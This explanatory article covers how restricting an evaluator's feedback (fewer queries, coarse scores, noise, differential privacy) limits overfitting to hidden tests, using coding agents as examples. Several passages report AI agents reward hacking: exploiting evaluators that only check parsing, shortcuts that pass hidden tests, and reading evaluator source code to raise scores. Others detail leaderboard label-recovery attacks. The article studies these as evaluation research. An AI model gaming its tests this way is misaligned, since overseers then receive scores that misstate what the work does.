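# Limiting the Feedback an Evaluator Gives a Learner: Coarse Scores, Hidden Tests and Overfitting

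## What does it mean to limit an evaluator's feedback?

Limiting an evaluator's feedback means restricting how much a learner can find out about a test from its results. The learner may be a person, a team or an AI system. The evaluator may be a set of withheld exam answers, a suite of software tests, or a second AI model that grades the first one's work. The restriction matters when the learner can revise its work after seeing each result and submit it again. After enough rounds, the learner can end up with work that suits this particular test but is no better at the task the test is meant to measure.

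Machine learning competitions are a familiar case. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, asks entrants to predict labels it withholds and ranks teams on a public leaderboard during the contest. Competitors complained on its forums about public scores that were higher than the final ones. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), Kaggle defended against this mainly by limiting how often teams could resubmit and, to some extent, how precisely it reported scores. Blum and Hardt considered such rules poorly understood heuristics and looked for one with a guarantee.

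### The loop

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs on its own, has to write a small database. The database must accept requests in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of tables, and return the right rows. The agent has a written specification and can write and run its own tests. An evaluator has 1,000 hidden tests, which the agent cannot see. Each test consists of a request and its correct result.

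The agent submits a version of its program, which counts as one query. The evaluator runs the hidden tests and returns an answer, say 712 passes. The agent rewrites the code that sorts rows, submits again and gets 731, so it keeps the change. Its next version scores 725, so it goes back to the one that scored 731. Submissions from the second query on are adaptive, meaning that the agent chose them based on earlier answers. The sequence of answers (712, 731, 725) is the transcript. The feedback channel is every route by which information passes from evaluator to agent, including unintended ones such as the wording of an error message.

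*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) uses this arrangement for 134 tasks, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. The agent works in a software container that holds the task materials and some local checking tools. When it submits, a server copies its code into a separate container that holds the hidden tests, runs them, returns the feedback the task allows and destroys the container. Depending on the task, the feedback is a score, a pass rate, a verdict for each test or a written diagnosis. The server also scores snapshots of the agent's work at fixed intervals but does not show the agent those results, so the researchers can follow its progress without giving it more information.

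The hidden tests are a holdout set, data kept from the learner and used only to judge its submissions. The textbook justification for a holdout set assumes that the learner's work does not depend on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that in practice people rarely use a holdout set only once, and each reuse weakens the assumption. One way to preserve the assumption is to create the holdout set only after the search ends. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits a forecasting method, evaluates it, logs the result and keeps or reverts the change. The researchers assembled the final holdout data only after the agent had stopped.

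Software engineers have an older name for the evaluator, the test oracle. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that the oracle is the one part of a benchmark that the benchmark does not test, because any defect in the oracle would have to show up in the oracle's own verdicts.

### Counting bits

The standard measure of how much an answer can reveal is the number of different answers the evaluator could have returned. If there are N of them, the answer carries at most log₂ N bits. The counts for the database example are as follows.

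| What the evaluator returns | Possible answers | Bits per query | Bits over 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Number of tests passed, out of 1,000 | 1,001 | about 10 | about 500 |
| List of which tests passed | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | up to 1,000 | up to 50,000 |

Printing the total as a percentage with six decimal places would add no information, because the total can still take only 1,001 values. A free-text error message of 500 characters, however, can carry more than 3,000 bits, three times as much as the complete list of results.

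These figures are upper limits, and a learner often gets less information. If ten of the tests always pass or fail together, the list of results carries fewer than 1,000 bits. The total over the whole run matters because the learner remembers earlier answers and can combine them, and that total can also be below its limit. Fifty answers of "improved" or "not improved" could carry 50 bits, but if exactly one of them is going to be "improved", there are only fifty possible transcripts, so the answers carry less than 6 bits in total.

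Limited feedback here means restricting what an evaluator sends back to a learner. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) also uses the term "low-bandwidth", but it applies the limit to the answers an AI system gives. The system can choose only from a short list of replies, at the extreme yes or no, which is meant to stop it from persuading people to release it from confinement. Other proposals cap how much an overseer may read, so that no input can corrupt the overseer's judgement.

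### Four ways to narrow the channel

The simplest method is to allow fewer queries. Reducing the limit from fifty submissions to ten cuts the capacity of the pass totals from about 500 bits to about 100. EdgeBench's server enforces submission budgets and cooldowns, which are required waits between submissions. A cooldown limits the total number of submissions only if the run's length is limited. For example, a twelve-hour run with a half-hour cooldown allows about 24 submissions.

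An evaluator can also use fewer symbols, which engineers call quantising or coarsening. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran AI agents that developed machine learning models and queried a validation set after each attempt. The agents saw the numerical score in one condition and, in another, a single bit recording whether the new model beat the best one so far.

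A third method is to release new information less often. Blum and Hardt's mechanism compares each submission with the best score already on the board. If the submission beats that score by at least a fixed margin, called the step size, the participant sees a new, rounded score. Otherwise the participant sees the old score again. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.01, the board can change only about a hundred times, however many entries the participant submits.

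Finally, the evaluator can add noise. Suppose it shifts each total at random by up to 20 passes in either direction. The agent still receives a total out of 1,000, but it can no longer tell a program that passes 712 tests from one that passes 717. If the noise is fresh each time, the agent can gradually remove it by resubmitting the same program and averaging the answers, so noise works best together with a limit on queries. Dwork and colleagues combine noise with coarsening. Their procedure checks whether a result the analyst found on the training data also holds on the holdout set. If it does, the analyst receives only a confirmation; otherwise, the analyst receives a number with calibrated noise.

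All four methods also withhold information that a learner could use to make real improvements. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) reports that agents given only one end-to-end measure of performance made the obvious improvements, stalled after 8 to 12 iterations and then searched more or less at random. Whether limiting feedback is worth this loss depends on why the score is misleading.

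### Accidents of the test and flaws in the evaluator

Suppose the 1,000 hidden tests are a random draw from all the requests that users send, and two versions of the database would each handle exactly 70 per cent of those requests correctly. Chance alone typically moves a version's total by 14 or 15 passes, so one could easily score 712 and the other 694. The agent keeps the version that scored 712, although it is no better than the other and would score about 700 on average on a fresh draw. The chance difference between a version's result on a finite test and its result on the whole population is called sampling error. In Blum and Hardt's notation, it is the difference between the empirical loss R_S(f), the average loss of a submission f on the sample S, and the true loss R_D(f), its expected loss on the distribution D from which the sample came. It shrinks as the test grows, from typically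 about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 tests to about 0.14 with 100,000.

A learner that keeps picking the luckier version eventually overfits to the evaluator, scoring better on it than on fresh data from the same source. Deliberate attacks on hidden tests can make this gap much larger, and a very small test makes a large gap easy to produce. During the development of EdgeBench, one task asked agents to train a simulated walking robot, and the evaluator at first scored the robot on a single fixed episode. One run scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over a hundred others. ByteDance Seed responded by scoring such tasks over several hidden episodes.

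Now suppose instead that each of the 1,000 tests exercises one feature of SQL, while real users combine features. A program whose features work individually but fail when combined could pass all 1,000 tests, and it would pass a million more of the same kind. This is an evaluator flaw, a systematic difference between what the evaluator rewards and what is wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference. Coding agents could see and run tests of single features, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, and the researchers then scored the finished programs on hidden tests that combined those features. Scores on the visible tests were close to perfect, but Claude Code's scores on the hidden tests were roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes cruder flaws, in which evaluators checked only whether a program could parse the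 output and so could give a good score to an answer that broke the rules of the task.

Gaining a high score through such a flaw without doing the task as intended is reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to the gap between their visible and hidden scores, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. That seems right, since a program that is unfinished but exploits no flaw can leave the same gap. The absence of a gap isn't strong evidence against reward hacking either, because hidden tests that come from the same source as the visible ones share their flaws. *EvilGenie* (2025) found three cases in which a coding agent's shortcut passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were badly distributed.

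### Goodhart's law

All of this is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

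Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that the law's slogan form lumps together. In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. In the extremal form, selection leads to unusual cases where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. The model gives longer answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for its score yields longer answers that are no better. The adversarial form involves another agent with goals of its own. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to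 value alignment*, prove that over-optimising a measure can be either useless or harmful for the goal, depending on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

It is tempting to equate the regressional form with sampling error and the other three with evaluator flaws, but the match is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is an imperfect guide to playing ability however many players the team measures, so by the definitions used above this is a flaw. For feedback limits the useful question is whether more test data would remove the discrepancy, and that splits the error in a score into two parts:

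score − true worth = (score − average score over all tests from the same source) + (average score over all tests from the same source − true worth)

The first bracket is sampling error and the second is the evaluator flaw. To exploit sampling error, the agent needs facts about these particular 1,000 tests. Those facts are due to chance, so the agent can't work them out from the specification and has to learn them through the feedback channel. Limiting the feedback therefore limits how closely the agent can fit these tests. An experiment in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) shows how much such facts can raise a score. Agents that could read the evaluator's source code, including its fixed test cases, gained an average of 0.093 on the original tests but only 0.009 on tests from new distributions.

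Exploiting a flaw in the tests requires no such facts. A coding agent may well guess, before its first query, that the tests check features one at a time, and write its program accordingly. The evaluator may then answer every query with a single bit, "improved", and each answer will be correct by its own tests even though the program is useless to anyone who combines two features. No limit on the amount of feedback prevents this, and neither would more tests of the same kind. The remedy here is to write tests that combine features.

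## How can a learner overfit to a test it never sees?

A learner can overfit to a hidden test because every score depends on the hidden answers. One score reveals little about any single answer, but the learner can combine many scores. A test with nothing to learn isolates this effect. Suppose the evaluator tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and keeps the results secret. The learner submits lists of 1,000 guesses, and the evaluator returns the percentage of correct guesses in each list. No way of guessing beats any other, so every list has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, which is its expected score on fresh tosses. A learner whose list scores higher has overfitted to these particular tosses.

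### Five hundred random submissions

The learner submits 500 lists of random guesses. Each score is an average over 1,000 independent matches or misses, so its standard deviation is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points, and most lists score between 47 and 53 per cent. A given list has about a 1 in 750 chance of matching 548 or more of the tosses, so there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the 500 lists does. The expected best score is 54.8 per cent.

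The learner can do much better by combining lists. It keeps the about 250 lists that scored above 50 per cent and builds a new one by taking their majority vote on each toss. The new list scores about 65 per cent.

That figure takes two steps to derive. The scores are approximately normally distributed around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. Values in the upper half of a normal curve average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above the centre, so the average kept list scores 50 + 0.80 × 1.58, or about 51.26 per cent. Each kept list is therefore right on any one toss with probability 0.5126, and the lists' votes are independent because the learner drew the lists independently. Of 250 votes, an average of 128.15 will be right, 3.15 more than the 125 that make a tie. The standard deviation of that count is √(250 × 0.25), or 7.9 votes, so the expected lead is 0.40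 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds a point 0.40 standard deviations below its mean about 65.5 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about that often.

For k submissions and n labels, the same steps give an expected score of Φ(√(k/πn)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulates a slightly stronger attack on a test of 1,000 labels. This attack reverses every guess in the below-half lists instead of discarding them, so all k lists count in the vote. The formula becomes Φ(√(2k/πn)), which predicts a score of 79 per cent after 1,000 submissions. In the simulation, the score rose from 50 to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions.

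On fresh tosses, the best single list and the majority list both score 50 per cent on average. Blum and Hardt, who described this procedure and named it the boosting attack, showed as much in a simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard greatly overstated the accuracy of the final submission, which remained a random guess on the other 8,000. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000 labels counted. (Boosting is a standard technique in machine learning that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.)

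### Choosing a list and combining lists

The gap between the best list and the majority list grows quickly with more submissions. The figures below use the same approximations, again with 1,000 labels.

| Random submissions | Expected score of the best list | Expected score of the majority list | Either list on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.6% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 500 | 54.8% | 65.5% | 50% |
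| 5,000 | 55.8% | 89.6% | 50% |

Choosing the best of many lists gains little because large deviations are rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the score of a list fixed in advance exceeds its true accuracy by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With k such lists, the probability that at least one does so is at most k·exp(−2nt²). This bound falls below 1 once t exceeds √(ln k / (2n)), which is 5.6 percentage points for 500 lists and 6.5 for 5,000. The error from choosing among fixed lists is therefore of order √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt prove that a leaderboard cannot in general do better than this, even if participants choose all their submissions ahead of time.

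Combining lists is more effective because small advantages add up. Each kept list has an edge over chance of order 1/√n. When the number of votes is proportional to k, the right answer's expected lead is of order k/√n votes, while the random variation in the vote grows only as √k. The ratio of the lead to the random variation is therefore of order √(k/n).

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes the step from the first rate to the second as "an exponential loss in k". In the example, a learner that only picked its best list would need on the order of 10²² random submissions to reach the 65.5 per cent that voting reaches with 500. Voting needs very little adaptivity, because the learner can write all 500 lists before it sees any score, and only the final list depends on the scores.

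### One bit per query is enough

Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works even when the scores are imprecise. If each reported error rate is within 1/√n of the true one, then with probability 2/3 the final list's error rate is below one half by an amount of order √(k/n). For a test with 1,000 labels, the reported rates can be off by up to 3.2 percentage points. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, which was precise enough for any test of up to ten billion labels.

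In the 1,000-toss example, rounding the scores helps little unless it is coarse. If the evaluator rounds to whole percentages and the learner keeps only lists reported at 51 or more, the majority list scores about 67 per cent. That is slightly better than before, because the learner drops lists very close to 50 per cent, whose votes are mostly noise. Rounding to the nearest five points leaves about 28 lists reported at 55 or more. Their unrounded scores average 53.2 per cent, and their majority list still scores about 63 per cent. Rounding to the nearest ten points stops this version of the attack, because almost every random list is reported as 50.

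The attack uses only whether each score is above one half. The evaluator could therefore replace the score with a single bit, and the learner would still reach 65 per cent. Each bit is nearly as informative as a bit can be, because random lists fall above and below the threshold almost equally often. Coarse answers alone don't stop the attack if the threshold stays fixed where random lists split about evenly. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own mechanism, resists the attack because random lists beat the previous best score less and less often.

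A learner can overfit even when a leaderboard hides the scores and shows only ranks. Zheng considers such a leaderboard, which ranks entrants exactly by their best scores. Someone with two accounts can still reach a perfect score with roughly one submission per label, because a change in rank reveals a difference of a single correct answer.

### How much one precise number can carry

The boosting attack uses only one of the roughly 10 bits that an exact count of matches can carry. Feldman and colleagues cite a 1963 result by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showing that exact counts from on the order of n/log n queries determine all n two-way labels.

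Other scoring rules can reveal still more per query. Many competitions use log-loss, for which an entrant submits a probability for each possible label instead of a single guess. The score is the average of −ln p across the test examples, where p is the probability the entrant gave to the correct label. An entrant can choose the probabilities so that different sets of true labels produce different scores, and a single score then identifies several labels at once.

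Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered hidden test labels in a real competition on cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three categories, and Kaggle reported the log-loss on all of them without added noise. Whitehill recovered every label in 98 queries and reached fourth place among 848 contestants without training a model. Most of the queries revealed six labels each. Six three-way labels have 3⁶, or 729, combinations, so each of those scores revealed about 9.5 bits. The limit of five queries a day delayed the attack by no more than about twenty days. In the second stage, the same images made up a quarter of a larger test set. Whitehill kept the perfect public score until Kaggle ranked entrants on the whole set, when he fell to 225th place.

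*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single log-loss score of unlimited precision can reveal all N labels of a two-class test, or N bits of information, however large N is. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, one score reliably revealed all the labels only for tests with up to 10 labels. By recovering five labels per query, Aggarwal and colleagues obtained all 10,000 labels of simulated tests and all 25,000 labels of a real set of film reviews. They did not try to minimise the number of queries.

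Noise slows the recovery of test labels but does not prevent it. When Aggarwal and colleagues added bounded noise to the scores, the number of labels they could reliably recover from a single query fell from 12 at the lowest noise level to 6 at the highest. With enough queries, they still recovered every label in their simulations. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) also reports that fewer labels can be recovered as the noise grows. An evaluator that reports log-loss therefore has to limit both the precision of its scores and the number of queries.

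### Tests with more than two answers

A coin-flip test is unusually easy to overfit because each label has only two possible values. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of queries needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The extra information in each label does not fully explain this growth. Going from two classes to 1,000 raises the information in a label from 1 bit to about 10, but it multiplies the number of queries needed by hundreds.

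An attacker with prior knowledge can recover part of the difference. Feldman and colleagues tried their attacks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories, starting from a model that was already about 75 per cent accurate. The model's two most likely categories for an image usually included the right one, so their attacks only chose between those two. Their best attack overfitted by about 3 percentage points with 5,000 queries, compared with about 7 from the coin-flip formula for the same numbers of labels and queries. Feldman and colleagues suspect that attacks of this kind are too sophisticated for a well-intentioned researcher to carry out by accident.

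### Honest learners

A learner can also overfit without deliberately attacking the test. Suppose an honest learner guesses the 1,000 coin tosses and, like the coding agent working on its database, keeps only the revisions that raise its score. Each revision reverses 20 guesses. About 41 per cent of the early revisions raise the score by luck. Later ones succeed less often because they reverse more guesses that are already right. Adding up the expected gains gives a score of about 59 per cent after 100 revisions and 67 per cent after 500, slightly more than the boosting attack reaches with the same number of queries. The learner again needs only one bit each time, "higher" or "not higher", and its final list again scores 50 per cent on fresh tosses.

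Statisticians call a similar problem Freedman's paradox. In an example from Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), an analyst wants to explain blood pressure using hundreds of variables about diet. The analyst picks the variables that look related to blood pressure in the data, then tests a model built from them on the same data. The significance test is valid only if the analyst chose the variables without looking at that data, so it can show a strong relationship where none exists.

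The coin-flip calculation exaggerates the danger for most real work, because it assumes that no revision improves the true accuracy. In a real task some revisions do, and the learner has reasons for trying them beyond the last score. *train test split* (2025), a blog post, simulates a series of honest researchers who each keep whatever scores best on a shared test set. It argues that the real overestimate is probably much worse than its simulation suggests, partly because researchers avoid publishing negative results. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Blum and Hardt offer one possible explanation. Analysts who only check whether a new submission is well above their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder's rule to themselves, so they ignore most of the small, lucky gains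 that the coin-flip learner accumulates.

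## Why do fewer bits of feedback mean less overfitting?

A learner that receives few bits of feedback has few possible final submissions. Each has only a tiny chance of getting a badly misleading score on a random test, and because there are few of them, the chance that any does is also small. This is true however the learner chooses its submissions, so it applies to the boosting attack as well as to honest trial and error.

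### Listing the possible submissions

Take a learner that gets three answers, each "improved" or "not improved", before it hands in a final program. Its first program can't depend on the hidden tests, because the learner has no answers yet. Its second can depend on them only through the first answer, so there are at most two candidates for it. There are at most four candidates for the third program and eight for the final one. Someone who knew exactly how the learner works could write down all eight before the evaluator drew any tests. The tests then only determine which of the eight the learner hands in. If the learner makes random choices, we can imagine that it made them all in advance, so the list is still fixed.

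No program on that list depends on the tests, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one, as it did to the lists of coin-toss guesses fixed in advance. A program's population score is its average score over all tests from the same source. By the two-sided form of the inequality, a program's score on n random tests (on a scale from 0 to 1) differs from its population score by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²).

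The learner might hand in whichever of the eight programs has the most misleading score. As with the fixed lists, the probability that at least one score is misleading is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step that statisticians call a union bound. With M possible transcripts instead of eight, it gives

P(gap > t) ≤ 2M·exp(−2nt²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the final submission's score and its population score is at most

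√((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general statement as their Theorem 9. Write S for the random test, A(S) for the transcript it produces and Y for the set of possible transcripts. For each transcript y, let R(y) be the set of tests on which the learner's response to y would turn out badly. If P[S ∈ R(y)] ≤ β for every fixed y, then

P[S ∈ R(A(S))] ≤ |Y|·β.

"Badly" can mean anything here, including a false claim of statistical significance. The theorem applies equally to adaptive learners, because the number of possible transcripts is the product of the numbers of possible answers in each round, whatever the learner does between rounds.

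### Fifty queries on five thousand items

Suppose a test has 5,000 items, the learner gets 50 queries and δ is 0.05. With one-bit answers, M is 2⁵⁰ and ln M is 34.7. Adding ln(2/0.05), which is 3.7, gives 38.3. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.062. So with probability at least 95 per cent, the final submission's test score is within 6.2 percentage points of its population score. If the evaluator instead returns scores to four decimal places, each answer has about 10,000 possible values, so ln M rises to 460.5 and the bound to 21.5 percentage points.

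| Answer to each of 50 queries | Possible values | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1 | 1.9 points |
| "Improved" or "not improved" | 2 | 6.2 points |
| Score in whole percentages | 101 | 15.3 points |
| Exact number of correct items | 5,001 | 20.7 points |
| Score to four decimal places | about 10,000 | 21.5 points |

The last row applies to scores such as log-loss, which can use all four decimals. The row above it applies to a plain count of correct items, however many decimals the evaluator prints.

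Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of bits roughly doubles the bound, and quadrupling the number of test items halves it. To get the 6.2-point guarantee with four-decimal scores, the evaluator would need about 60,500 items, twelve times as many. Letting the learner stop at any point raises the bound only from 6.19 to 6.25 points, because there are fewer than 2⁵¹ transcripts of up to fifty answers. Counting only the positions of the improvements, as Bertran and colleagues do, makes the bound smaller.

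Limiting the number of queries does not by itself prevent overfitting. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes an analyst who overfits completely with two queries. The analyst constructs the first query so that the low-order digits of the exact answer encode the whole data set, then asks what fraction of cases belong to a set containing exactly those data points. The answer to the second query is 100 per cent on the data but can be close to zero in the population.

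Another way to protect the test is to use new items for every query, which Smith calls data splitting. This removes the need to count bits, but dividing 5,000 items among 50 queries leaves only 100 for each. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 50 scores then allow errors of up to 19.5 points. One-bit answers from the whole test give a much better final estimate, although the learner gets less information from each answer.

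The coin-toss attack gives a rough check on how much of the 6.2 points is slack in the proof. The version that reverses the below-half lists uses one bit per query and overfits by about 0.32·√(k/n) when the number of queries k is small compared with the number of labels n. For one-bit answers, the bound is about 0.59·√(k/n), ignoring the small term for δ. So in the worst case the bound is less than twice what a real attack achieves, and no proof could improve much on it without assuming something about the learner.

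### Answers that carry less than their maximum

Counting treats a transcript that almost never occurs like any other. Suppose each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being "improved", whatever came before. All 2⁵⁰ transcripts remain possible, but most answers are predictable, and the fifty together carry only 14.3 bits on average. The quantity that takes this into account is mutual information. For a test S and a final submission W, it's the average of

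ln [P(S, W) / (P(S)·P(W))],

the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were independent. It is zero if the submission doesn't depend on the test. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used mutual information to study an analyst who computes many results and chooses one to report. If each result has an error with a spread of at most σ, the selection biases the reported result by at most σ·√(2I) on average, where I is the mutual information between the choice and the results. For an analyst who reports the largest of 1,000 results that are all pure noise, I is ln 1,000, so the bound is 3.7 standard deviations, while the actual bias is about 3.2.

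Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to learners with infinitely many possible outputs. For scores between 0 and 1, their bound is

|expected gap| ≤ √(I(S;W) / 2n).

They state it for a training set, but the proof needs only some data and an output that depends on it, so it holds equally for a hidden test. The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one, in which an unrelated test from the same source grades the submission. In the imaginary situation the average gap is zero and large gaps are exponentially rare, as in Hoeffding's inequality. A standard result called the Donsker–Varadhan formula then limits how far the average gap g in the real situation can be from zero. For every number λ,

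I(S;W) ≥ λg − λ²/(8n).

The right-hand side is largest when λ = 4ng. That gives I(S;W) ≥ 2ng², which rearranges to the bound.

With 5,000 items, the 14.3 bits in the example limit the average gap to 3.2 points, compared with 5.9 points for a full 50 bits. Mutual information also accounts for noise, which counting possible scores can't do because a noisy score has as many possible values as an exact one. In an example from Russo and Zou, the bound falls from 3.7 to 2.1 standard deviations if the analyst reports one of the top 100 of 1,000 results at random instead of the largest.

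### Averages and rare disasters

Mutual information is an average, so a low value can still allow a small chance of severe overfitting. An evaluator for the 1,000 coin tosses could publish all the answers with probability 1 per cent and otherwise publish nothing. The mutual information would be only 10 bits and the average overfitting half a percentage point, but one learner in a hundred would get a perfect score. A learner that receives ten yes-or-no answers also gets at most 10 bits, but by Theorem 9 its chance of a perfect score is at most 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

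Xu and Raginsky derive a guarantee for individual runs from mutual information, but their bound depends on the information divided by the accepted risk of failure. For 50 bits, 5,000 items and a 5 per cent risk, the bound is 53 points, compared with 6.2 from counting.

Dwork and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, max-information, for this reason. It's the smallest k such that seeing the transcript never makes any particular test more than 2ᵏ times as probable as it was before. An approximate version allows an exception with some small probability β. If the approximate max-information is k, then for any bad event,

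P(bad event) ≤ 2ᵏ × (its largest probability for a fixed transcript) + β.

In the example of the accidental publication, the max-information is the full 1,000 bits, unless one ignores the 1 per cent of runs in which it happens. Approximate max-information ignores outcomes with total probability up to β. For an evaluator with a finite set of transcripts Y, it is at most log₂(|Y|/β), so fifty one-bit answers give at most 50 bits plus a small term, log₂(1/β). Max-information adds up over successive answers, and nothing the learner does with the answers afterwards can increase it.

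Max-information is useful for more than average scores. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses it to correct significance tests that an analyst chose after looking at the data. If the choice had a max-information of k bits, the analyst divides the usual p-value threshold by 2ᵏ. With 10 bits, a threshold of 0.05 falls to about 0.00005.

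### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, another way to prevent overfitting, came from research on protecting people whose records are in a database. An evaluator is ε-differentially private if replacing any single test item changes the probability of any set of transcripts by at most a factor of e^ε. This limits how much the answers can depend on each item, but not how long they can be.

To see why this prevents overfitting, suppose one test item is replaced with a fresh one before the run. The probability of any given submission changes by at most a factor of e^ε. The learner now knows nothing about the original item, so its submission does no better on that item than on any other fresh item. The submission's expected score on the real test can therefore exceed its expected population score by at most e^ε − 1, which is about ε when ε is small.

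Suppose an evaluator with 5,000 items reports one score after adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve, with a scale of 2 percentage points. Replacing an item changes the exact score by at most 0.02 points, a hundredth of the noise scale, so ε is 0.01 and the expected overfitting is at most about one point. This bound holds however many decimals the evaluator reports. Counting the possible answers would give no guarantee here, because their number is unlimited.

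In the reverse case, an evaluator truthfully answers one question, "Is the label of item 17 positive?" The answer is a single bit, so it barely changes the bound from counting. But replacing item 17 can flip the answer with certainty, which no finite ε allows. An exact "improved" or "not improved" isn't differentially private either, since changing one item can move the score across the threshold. Dwork and colleagues call the two approaches "incomparable" because neither short answers nor differential privacy guarantees the other.

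Max-information applies to both short answers and ε-private ones. When items are drawn independently and β is 0.05, a theorem of Dwork and colleagues limits the max-information of the noisy score above to about 1.7 bits. Max-information adds up across answers, so an evaluator can mix the two kinds in any order and still have a guarantee.

Most practical systems use a looser definition, approximate differential privacy, which tolerates a small extra probability of failure. Under this definition, the total ε over k queries grows only as √k, rather than as k under the strict one. According to Smith, an evaluator that adds suitable noise can therefore answer k adaptive queries to within α using on the order of √k/α² items. Giving exact averages or splitting the data requires at least k/α² items.

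Under the looser definition, approximate privacy, it matters whether a short answer comes before or after the private one. Rogers and colleagues prove that approximate privacy limits max-information when the data items are independent. But they also construct a case in which a short answer, followed by an approximately private one, reveals the entire data set. The short answer can make the items dependent on one another, given what the learner now knows, and then the guarantee for the second answer no longer applies. Running the approximately private step first avoids this.

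### When the guarantee holds

This argument assumes that the test is fresh. A language model trained on the test items violates that assumption before its first query. Answers used in earlier projects count too. If a team used 50 one-bit answers from the same test last month and starts another 50 with what it learned, M is 2¹⁰⁰ and the bound is 8.5 points. Answers also add up across two teams that share what they learned from the test.

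Theorem 9 holds for any distribution of tests, but the step that uses Hoeffding's inequality requires independent items. If the 5,000 items come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, they are equivalent to only 500 independent items, and the bound for fifty one-bit answers rises from 6.2 to 19.6 points.

The set of possible answers and the limit on queries must both be fixed before anyone looks at the test. If the person running the evaluation sees the scores before deciding how precisely to report them, that decision also passes on information. Limiting written comments to 500 characters technically meets the condition, because it makes the set of possible comments finite, but fifty such comments could carry some 150,000 bits, and the bound for 5,000 items is then far above 100 points.

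Finally, the learner must not get information about the test by another route, such as an error message or a readable file. Bertran and colleagues enforced this with software rather than instructions, keeping the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and letting agents query them only through an evaluation program.

### Rich feedback need not cause overfitting

The 21.5 points for four-decimal scores are an upper limit, and a learner may stay far below it. One reason is that a long answer can still reveal little about the test's chance features. Russo and Zou discuss a biologist who measures many biomarkers, selects the one that varies most and reports its average. Although the selection may depend heavily on the data, it adds no bias if the measurements are independent and normally distributed, because the sample average is then statistically independent of the sample variance.

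Strong signals also reduce overfitting. Russo and Zou simulated an analyst who reports the largest of 1,000 results, 999 of them pure noise and one with a real effect. As they increased the effect from one to four standard deviations, the analyst picked the real one more reliably, and both the information used and the bias fell. Something similar should hold for the agent that writes a database. If a new version would pass 90 per cent of all requests and the old one 70 per cent, almost any draw of 1,000 tests would favour the new version. The answer "improved" is then nearly certain in advance, so the agent learns almost nothing from it about these particular tests.

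A learner may also make little use of the feedback it receives. The theorem requires only that the test's influence reach the final submission through a short message, which may be the learner's own conclusion. Suppose a researcher sees fifty exact scores but always chooses one of 1,000 standard recipes listed in advance. Then M is 1,000, and the bound is 3.3 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest this is why years of reuse have done so little damage to public machine learning benchmarks. Winning strategies can often be described as a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a training schedule.

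None of these bounds limits the harm from a flaw in the evaluator, because the same evaluator produces both the score and the population score. With five million single-feature SQL tests, the bound for fifty one-bit answers would fall to 0.2 points, but it would still cover only the program's pass rate on single-feature tests.

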